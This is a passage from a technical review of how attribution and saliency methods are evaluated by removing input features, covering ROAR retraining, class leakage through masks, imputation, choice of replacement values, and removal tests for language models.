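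Hooker and colleagues conceded that the retrained model is a different one, but argued that the test is still meaningful. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. Otherwise, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information. Measuring at several removal levels should expose redundancy, because accuracy will fall sharply once the last copy is gone. This helps only if the heatmap ranks the copies near each other. In the two-pixel example, the heatmap ranks the second copy last, so accuracy falls sharply only at the very end, and that fall is little help in judging the top of the ranking.

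Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, objected to the reasoning behind retraining. They argued that when a single trained model's output falls, the cause is unambiguous, because the experimenter replaced some features and the replacement lowered that model's output. What would have happened if the altered input had been familiar is a question about a different model, trained on different data.

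An artificial test that Hooker and colleagues offered in support of ROAR illustrates the disagreement well. Each data point has 16 features, of which only the first four carry information about the label:

x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0 and y = 0 otherwise

Here z determines the label, η is noise shared by all the features, and ε is small separate noise. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, and d is a fixed random vector. Hooker and colleagues fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones were left to remove. They concluded that only ROAR showed that the ranking was bad.

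But the fitted model uses the twelve features. They measure the shared noise, which is ten times as strong as the signal, so the least-squares fit gives them weights that help cancel the noise in the other four features. Removing the twelve without refitting brings the noise back. A new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, so retraining hides the original model's dependence on the twelve. The ranking is the worst possible one for information about the label, but it is much less bad as a description of what the original model relied on, and the fall in accuracy without retraining was partly correct.

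### Class leakage through the mask

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new classifier can learn from the grey patches. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good heatmap marks the object, and ROAR paints it grey. The new classifier then only has to check which side is grey, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap gets a bad score.

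Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the patches reveal about an image's class. They turned each heatmap into a black-and-white mask showing only which pixels would be removed, and trained a ResNet-18 network to predict the class from the masks alone. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one attribution method, compared with about 85% for a network given the full images.

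They described the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which is the amount that knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered image. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask, and the third is the part of that information that cannot be recovered from the altered image. When one fixed colour marks every removed pixel, a network can recover the mask from the image, so the third term is zero and all the class information in the mask counts towards the score. Rong and colleagues confirmed that a small network could tell replaced pixels from original ones almost without error.

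The leak raises accuracy in both removal orders, which worsens a heatmap's score under MoRF, where low accuracy is good, and improves it under LeRF, where high accuracy is good. For example, a useless heatmap could cause pixels to be removed from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained classifier would then identify the class from the position of the removed patch, giving the heatmap a perfect LeRF score.

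### ROAD and noisy linear imputation

To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels using a method they called noisy linear imputation. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted mean of the eight pixels around it, with weight 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If some neighbours are also missing, their values are unknowns too, and the method solves all the equations together. It then adds a little random noise to stop a network from detecting the pattern of exact averages.

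It made the results on CIFAR-10 much more consistent. The table shows rank correlations between different tests' rankings of eight attribution methods, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Tests compared | Fixed mean colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
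| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now hardly changed the ranking. Their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR. Changing the replacement value also reversed some results. Among four variants of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version came last under MoRF with the fixed colour and retraining, but first with imputation.

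Leakage can explain the gain with retraining better than the gain without it, because a classifier that never trained on masked images could not have learned what the masks mean. Without retraining, the gain more likely occurs because imputed images look more like photographs and disturb the classifier less.

The two findings did not hold up equally well on Food-101, which has larger and more detailed images. Rankings with and without retraining still agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.81 in both orders, which supports skipping retraining. But ROAD's own MoRF and LeRF rankings had a correlation of −0.03, lower than the 0.32 for the fixed colour. Rong and colleagues noted that the curves on this dataset lie very close together, so small differences can reorder the methods, and that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since the two orders can measure different things. Even so, a researcher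 using ROAD on Food-101 would have to choose a removal order, and that choice would determine which method ranked first.

### The advantage of blurry heatmaps

ROAR may also be biased toward smooth heatmaps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced the attribution method InputIBA in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. When they ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, InputIBA scored slightly below two methods that produce smooth heatmaps. They suspected that smoothness was the reason, and when they blurred InputIBA's heatmaps, it matched the other two methods.

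Song, Cha and Seo (2026) tested this systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They first compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed scattered single pixels, and the other removed one rectangle of the same total area.

| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after retraining, random pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
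| Accuracy after retraining, random rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neither removal uses any knowledge of the classifier, yet the rectangle looks like an excellent attribution method, because a network can infer a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a whole missing bird. This weakens the most striking result of the ROAR experiments, that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat scattered random pixels by a wide margin. Both methods also removed compact areas, so random pixels are too easy a control for them. A fairer control would remove random areas of similar size and shape.

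Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps with a Gaussian filter, or spread their peaks with a filter that gives each pixel the highest score nearby. They tested each filter in 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine heatmaps and three removal levels. Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The other filter improved the ROAR score in 74 and the ROAD score in 76. Imputation therefore does not remove this bias, and may even contribute to it, since estimates from neighbours restore scattered pixels well and large holes badly.

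Neither filter has access to the classifier, so neither can add information about it to the heatmap. Song and colleagues proved that a ROAR score can improve even when a change removes all such information. Their example has two features, each an independent coin toss, and the label equals the first. The model relies on one of the two features, chosen at random, and a faithful heatmap ranks that feature first. Removing the top-ranked feature then destroys the label information only half the time. If a filter changes every heatmap to rank the first feature top, removal destroys the label information every time, so the score improves even though the heatmap now contains no information about the model.

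The blurring experiment is weaker evidence of bias than the rectangle. Averaging can make a noisy measurement more accurate without adding information, so some blurred heatmaps may actually have ranked the pixels better, but this cannot explain the rectangle's result. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a heatmap's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels have similar scores, alongside its ROAR result. Across unfiltered methods, a linear fit on total variation alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy.

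The direction of the bias depends on whether the network is retrained. Scattered heatmaps had the advantage in experiments by Stassin and colleagues, who did not retrain, but a retrained network learns to ignore scattered damage.

### Negative scores and fine-tuning

Blurriness can explain why some methods beat random ordering under ROAR, but not why well-regarded methods such as Integrated Gradients did worse than random. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues traced much of that failure to negative scores. They divided removal tests into inference schemes, which leave the classifier unchanged, and retraining schemes such as ROAR. They object that ROAR requires removing everything useful for the task, while an attribution method is meant to find only what one model used.

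Suppose that a stroke appears in both ones and sevens, and that the classifier treats it as evidence for a 1 and against a 7. The stroke has a high score in pictures of ones and a negative score in pictures of sevens. Removing pixels in order of score, highest first, erases the stroke from the ones and leaves it in the sevens. In the altered dataset, the stroke identifies a 7 perfectly, and a retrained network will learn this. Cai and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such shared features become more informative after removal. This is close to the leak that Rong and colleagues found, since in both cases the removal itself adds information about the class to the image.

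One fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Another is to keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so that high accuracy indicates good attributions. Cai and colleagues also proposed fine-tuning the original model on the altered images instead of training from scratch, which saves time and keeps the result closer to the original. In KAFT-C, the version that needs the least computation, they retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, KAFT-C ran about 100 times faster than full retraining.

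The table shows accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed, as reported in the extended version of the paper (2025). Lower is better for ROAR, and higher is better for the other two.

| Test and dataset | Random ordering | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR, MNIST | 78.62% | 88.93% | 89.30% | 97.02% |
| ROAR, CIFAR-10 | 63.34% | 74.05% | 84.16% | 79.54% |
| Keep and retrain, MNIST | 78.62% | 94.38% | 97.34% | 98.99% |
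| Keep and retrain, CIFAR-10 | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| KAFT-C, MNIST | 32.87% | 59.15% | 74.22% | 96.47% |
| KAFT-C, CIFAR-10 | 19.12% | 19.81% | 23.89% | 31.57% |

The MNIST results for Integrated Gradients support the diagnosis. A network trained on only the lowest-scored tenth of the pixels reached 97.02% accuracy, nearly as high as one trained on the highest-scored tenth. Both ends of a signed ranking contain pixels that matter, and random ordering, which keeps mostly pixels from the middle, does worse than either. This fits the earlier finding that squaring the scores, which discards their sign, lifted the basic methods just above chance.

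Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels, and judged it a poor way to distinguish methods. Cai and colleagues reply that the earlier comparison mixed signed heatmaps with squared ones, which made ROAR seem better at distinguishing methods than it was. In their own CIFAR-10 results with full retraining, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients still differ by less than half a point, which is within the variation between runs, and the gap widens beyond that only with fine-tuning.

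They cite Integrated Gradients' first place as support for their tests, because its theory led them to expect that result. This is partly circular, since such tests are meant to find out whether the theory holds in practice. Integrated Gradients also had an advantage, because the reference image it uses to compute scores also supplied the value that replaced removed pixels. The ImageNet results are more informative because they went against expectation. Cai and colleagues measured the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing the highest-scored pixels. For removal, they ranked pixels by the magnitude of their scores. Integrated Gradients scored 21.50 on a ResNet-50 but only 3.31 on Swin-T, a transformer, where it was barely distinguishable from random ordering. A version averaged over noisy inputs scored about 30 on both. They suggest that noise helps by varying the path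 along which the method adds up derivatives. They did not check whether the averaged heatmaps were also smoother, which might have improved the scores in the same way as blur.

### Training one model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues proposed training the model to handle removed features before explaining its predictions. They worked with text, where the features are words and a special mask symbol is a common replacement. Their reason for wanting familiar inputs differs from that of Hooker and colleagues. If a model never saw the mask symbol during training, its response to the symbol depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, so a score that depends on these factors misleads them.

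During training, they added to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but with a random 50% to 95% of the words removed. The same model can then be used for both the task and the removal test, without retraining. This lets a researcher test a single explanation of the model in use, which ROAR does not allow. Across six datasets, the extra training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. In a separate test with randomly removed words, it raised accuracy by up to 22.9 points over ordinary training.

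Masked training also changed the scores of explanations. Comprehensiveness, one of the measures Hase and colleagues used, is the fall in the model's confidence after the words marked as important are removed, so it resembles a MoRF score. For LIME on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, it dropped from 52.0 points with ordinary training to 36.3 with masked training. Hase and colleagues interpreted such drops as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had made it too easy to lower the model's confidence. Part of the drop may instead reflect a change in the model itself, because a model trained on inputs with missing words learns to use whatever words remain and may depend less on any few of them. Masked training therefore suits a model that its developers can still train, and its results do not carry over to an existing model trained without it.

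## The choice of replacement values, 2022 to 2026

Retraining and masked training adapt a model to altered inputs. A researcher who has to test an existing model can only choose what replaces the removed features. That choice can determine which attribution method ranks highest, even if the model only adds up its features.

### How the replacement value can reverse a ranking

Take f = 3a + 2b + c again, with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 5, and suppose the three features average 0, 1 and 4.5 across the data. Removing c first gave the best score when removed features were set to zero, but it gives the worst score when they are set to their means.

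| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| c, b, a | 12, 11.5, 9.5, 6.5 | 2.125 |
| a, b, c | 12, 9, 7, 6.5 | 3.375 |
| Average of all six possible orders | 12, 10.17, 8.33, 6.5 | 2.75 |

In any linear model, replacing the value xᵢ of a feature with rᵢ lowers the output by

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ),

where wᵢ is the feature's weight. AOPC is highest when the features with the largest drops go first. With zeros, the drops for c, b and a are 5, 4 and 3. With the means, they are 0.5, 2 and 3, because c contributes a lot to the output but is barely above its usual value. Both rankings are correct, but they compare the input with different things, one with zero and the other with a typical input.

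In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) worked out which attribution methods the choice of perturbation favours. With zero replacement in a linear model, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and the sliding-window method get the lowest deletion score, and all of them rank features by wᵢxᵢ. For adding random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of replacing it, they concluded that plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which rank features by wᵢ, are optimal.

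The second proof has a sign error. The noise averages 1/2, so adding it to a feature raises the output by wᵢ/2 on average. In the example, adding noise to a, then b, then c takes the expected output from 12 to 13.5, 14.5 and 15, while the reverse order gives 12.5, 13.5 and 15. Ranking by weight, highest first, therefore gives the worst expected deletion score. Still, the two kinds of removal can favour different methods, because the best order depends only on the weights under added noise, but also on the feature values under zero replacement.

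### Missingness bias

In a deep network, the replacement values can also act as evidence for a class. Jain and colleagues (2022) studied how blanked patches push a classifier towards particular classes, an effect they called missingness bias. For example, a photograph with many blank squares may start to look like a checkerboard. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 images made only of replacement values, it confidently predicted some class for most kinds of replacement.

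The strength of the effect depends on how the network was trained. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained by a more elaborate procedure that used many artificially altered images. The second network still recognised the correct class when mean-colour patches covered much of the picture, while the standard network soon lost confidence. A person could not have predicted this difference by looking at the patched image.

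Blücher and colleagues therefore measured the network's response directly, with a score called R-OMS (reference-out-of-model-scope). They remove regions in random order, track the probability of the class predicted for the intact image, and compute the area under the curve, averaged over many random orders:

R-OMS = average area under the random-ordering curve

R-OMS uses a random control to describe the removal procedure. A high value means that the prediction changes little under random removal, which is taken as a sign that the altered images are reliable inputs. The choice of replacement affected R-OMS most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the regions.

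### Symmetric relevance gain

They then tested how much these choices affect the ranking of attribution methods. They built 40 removal procedures from five replacements, four numbers of regions and the two ResNet-50 networks, and used each to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images. The five replacements were the mean colour, patches from random training images, a colour taken from the same image, simple inpainting from neighbouring pixels, and inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates realistic image content. The 40 procedures produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF. Three of the methods show how contradictory the results can be:

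| Replacement and order | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-image patches, MoRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients |
| Training-image patches, LeRF | LRP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting, MoRF | LRP | Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting, LeRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradients |

Sorting the procedures by R-OMS revealed some pattern in the results. MoRF rankings agreed when R-OMS was high, and LeRF rankings agreed best when it was moderate. When it was low, random ordering beat established methods under both MoRF and LeRF. Part of the reason is that a good ranking sometimes has little room to improve on a random one. If random removal destroys the prediction within a few steps, the random curve is already near zero and a good MoRF ranking can hardly go lower, while a good LeRF ranking can hardly do better than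 random removal that does little damage.

Blücher and colleagues combined the two tests so that the random curve cancels out. Writing LeRF and MoRF for the areas under the two curves, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is

SRG = (LeRF − R-OMS) + (R-OMS − MoRF) = LeRF − MoRF

A higher SRG is better, and a random ordering scores zero on average. SRG is essentially the ABPC score of 2015, which later work had mostly ignored. It reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the 40 procedures was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF part alone and 0.0128 for the LeRF part alone.

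But SRG still depends on the replacement value, as the linear example shows. Ranking the features c, b, a gives a gap between the curves of 1.0 when zeros replace the features and −1.25 when the means do. Subtracting the curves cancels the random control, but each feature's drop still depends on the value that replaced it.

Picard and colleagues found this dependence in practice. They computed SRG for 12 attribution methods with 10 replacement values, and the rankings were about as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. They suggest that their result differs from that of Blücher and colleagues because Blücher and colleagues had not tried replacements that remove enough information. This is probably only part of the explanation, because one of the replacements Blücher and colleagues did try, patches from other training images, had made the prediction collapse quickly. Picard and colleagues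 also ranked twice as many methods, so methods with similar scores had more chances to swap places.

*MambaLIFT* gives a more recent example of the problem. With mean-colour replacement, its attribution method beat its closest rival, MambaLRP, on the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves for both networks tested. With blur, the researchers showed only that the method was not meaningfully worse than MambaLRP on the smaller network and equivalent to it on the larger one. They had tuned both methods using mean-colour replacement.

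Blücher and colleagues also measured how much an attribution method gains when the test uses the same replacement value as the method, as happened with Integrated Gradients in the experiments by Cai and colleagues. They used Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values computed with the same inpainting had an SRG of 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour had 0.40. LRP had 0.35, so Shapley values scored higher than LRP even without the matching replacement value.

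Matching an attribution method's reference values to the test's replacement values does not always improve its score. In the mean-colour test on the smaller *MambaLIFT* network, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 with a mean-colour reference, but 2.54 when averaged over four noise references. Matching is optimal in a linear model, where Integrated Gradients with reference values r ranks features by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), the best possible order when the test uses r as the replacement.

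### Why stable insertion rankings can mislead

In their main experiment, Picard and colleagues computed deletion and insertion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on ImageNet, using 11 replacement values that included single colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. On a ResNet-50, the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value, but the insertion ranking stayed much the same. The insertion ranking was somewhat less stable on a vision transformer.

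They argue that this stability is no reason to trust insertion. They measured how far an image is off-distribution by the distance between the network's internal features for it and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score, on average, came from strongly off-distribution images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. An insertion run starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so the methods that make the image recognisable to the network in the fewest steps score best. The same methods may score best whatever the starting image, without being the most faithful.

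The shape of the heatmap may also affect the scores. Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, introduced the HSIC attribution method and compared it with RISE. On a ResNet-50, HSIC had the better deletion score (0.105 against 0.114) and RISE the better insertion score (0.554 against 0.481). They suggested that sharp heatmaps score better on deletion, because removing a few well-chosen pixels can make the prediction fall, while more spread-out heatmaps like those of RISE score better on insertion, because they also restore useful secondary evidence early.

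Picard and colleagues conclude that a replacement should remove the information in a region while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the standard replacements did both well. Those that lowered the class scores most also moved images furthest from the training data, and those that kept images closer to it left more of the original information in place.

### Inpainting and model-specific replacement

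Inpainting is the obvious way to keep altered images realistic. In the experiments by Blücher and colleagues, diffusion inpainting had the highest R-OMS. The network's response also closely resembled that of a vision transformer that skips the removed patches, which requires no replacement values. They saw this as an argument for diffusion inpainting, although it takes far more computation than filling in a colour.

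Picard and colleagues object that inpainting can put back the evidence the test is meant to remove. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful heatmap ranks the snow first. When the experimenter removes it, the inpainting model uses the rest of the snowy scene to fill the gaps with more snow. The prediction does not fall, so the faithful heatmap gets a poor deletion score. A heatmap that wrongly ranks the dog first scores no better, because the inpainting model may replace the dog with snow, which adds evidence for the prediction.

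This objection also affects how to interpret R-OMS. A prediction may persist after random removal because the altered images are reliable inputs, or because the replacement restored what was missing. A procedure that left every image unchanged would have the highest R-OMS. A high value is therefore good evidence for a replacement only if separate evidence shows that it removed the information.

Picard and colleagues propose making a separate replacement image for each network. They start from the average frequency content of the training images, which helps the result look natural. They then adjust the phases of those frequencies to bring the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the layer has almost nothing to base a class on. The images for nine ImageNet networks looked very different from each other, which supports their view that no single colour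 is neutral for every network.

The new replacement achieved a better balance between removing information and staying close to the training data. However, the method partly guarantees this result for a fully replaced image, because features near zero produce weak class scores and limit the distance to the nearest training image. Neither guarantee applies for most of a deletion run, when only patches of the photograph have been replaced. The better balance also does not show that the resulting deletion scores rank attribution methods correctly, since testing that would require knowing which pixels a network uses.

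### Testing the tests on networks with known answers

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built networks for which it is known which input features the network uses. They set the weights by hand because training does not guarantee that a network will use the intended features. In one of their experiments, a trained network reached 100% accuracy by relying only on the objects at the edge and ignoring those in the centre, which it was supposed to use.

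Their main network counts the pixels of several target colours and reports which colour is most common. For a target colour (R, G, B), it computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

where each I is 1 if its colour channel has exactly the right value and 0 otherwise, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. C is therefore 1 only when all three channels match. Every pixel in a target colour matters equally, and background pixels do not matter at all.

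They built a second version to imitate a trained network's unreliable response to unfamiliar inputs. Any colour that is neither a target nor the background activates extra channels, which feed into the count through random connections. They then ranked attribution methods by agreement with the known answer and compared that ranking with the one from each removal test. The table shows the rank correlations.

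| Test | Unfamiliar colours ignored | Unfamiliar colours disturb the network |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Sensitivity-N removes random sets of pixels and compares the change in output with the sum of those pixels' attribution scores. All three tests did worse when unfamiliar colours disturbed the network, and the insertion ranking became almost unrelated to the known answer. This fits the finding by Picard and colleagues that insertion depends most on off-distribution images. The correlations in the first column are also well below 1, partly because the comparison with the known answer used the size of the scores, while deletion and insertion use only their order.

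Zhang and colleagues also knew the right replacement value, the dark grey of the background, with all three channels at 20. Integrated Gradients passed their accuracy threshold with this grey as the reference and failed with pure black, although the two colours look nearly the same. The networks are small and artificial, and their response to unfamiliar colours is random by design, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a trained network.

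### Removal tests for language models

Removing words from a text also creates unfamiliar inputs. DeYoung and colleagues (2020) popularised two removal measures in ERASER, a collection of text tasks for evaluating explanations: comprehensiveness, which Hase and colleagues used, and sufficiency. If f is the model's probability for its answer, x is the text and r is the set of words marked as important, then

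comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness. Its sufficiency score is low, because its words alone preserve the prediction.

Zhao and Shan (2024) replaced the fixed set of words with a random one. Each word has a score s between 0 and 1, and the experimenter keeps it with probability s, or sets its internal representation to zero. This gives a soft version of sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, the experimenter keeps each word with probability 1 − s instead. Let D be the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for the original and the altered text, and D₀ the distance when every word is zero. The soft scores are

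Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀ for sufficiency

Soft-NC = D / D₀ for comprehensiveness

and higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method that gives high scores to everything does well on Soft-NS even if its scores are meaningless, because it keeps more words. The table shows results for film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Value Zeroing measures the effect of zeroing one word at a time. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with the model's attention.

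| Source of scores | Expected number of words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |

Random numbers beat every method except Grad-ELLM. To correct this, Huang and Chan raise each of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 keep 1.1 words on average. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words on average, and their order stays the same. This tests every method with the same expected number of words. They repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve.

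Huang and Chan tested nine sources of scores on five datasets with the open models Llama and Mistral. After the correction, random numbers had the lowest average sufficiency score on both models. The comprehensiveness results were less convincing, because random numbers still beat three established methods on one model and two on the other. In the curves for SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, most methods beat random numbers only when π was above about 0.5. They could not tell whether this was because the models need many words of context or because the methods rank the top words badly.

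Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. On one model, the comprehensiveness lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the values were several times larger than on the other datasets. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.550, behind Value Zeroing at 0.568 and attention at 0.567. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines for each dataset and model according to which number scored best on these same measures. On ordinary deletion, Value Zeroing came first on Llama and attention came first on Mistral.
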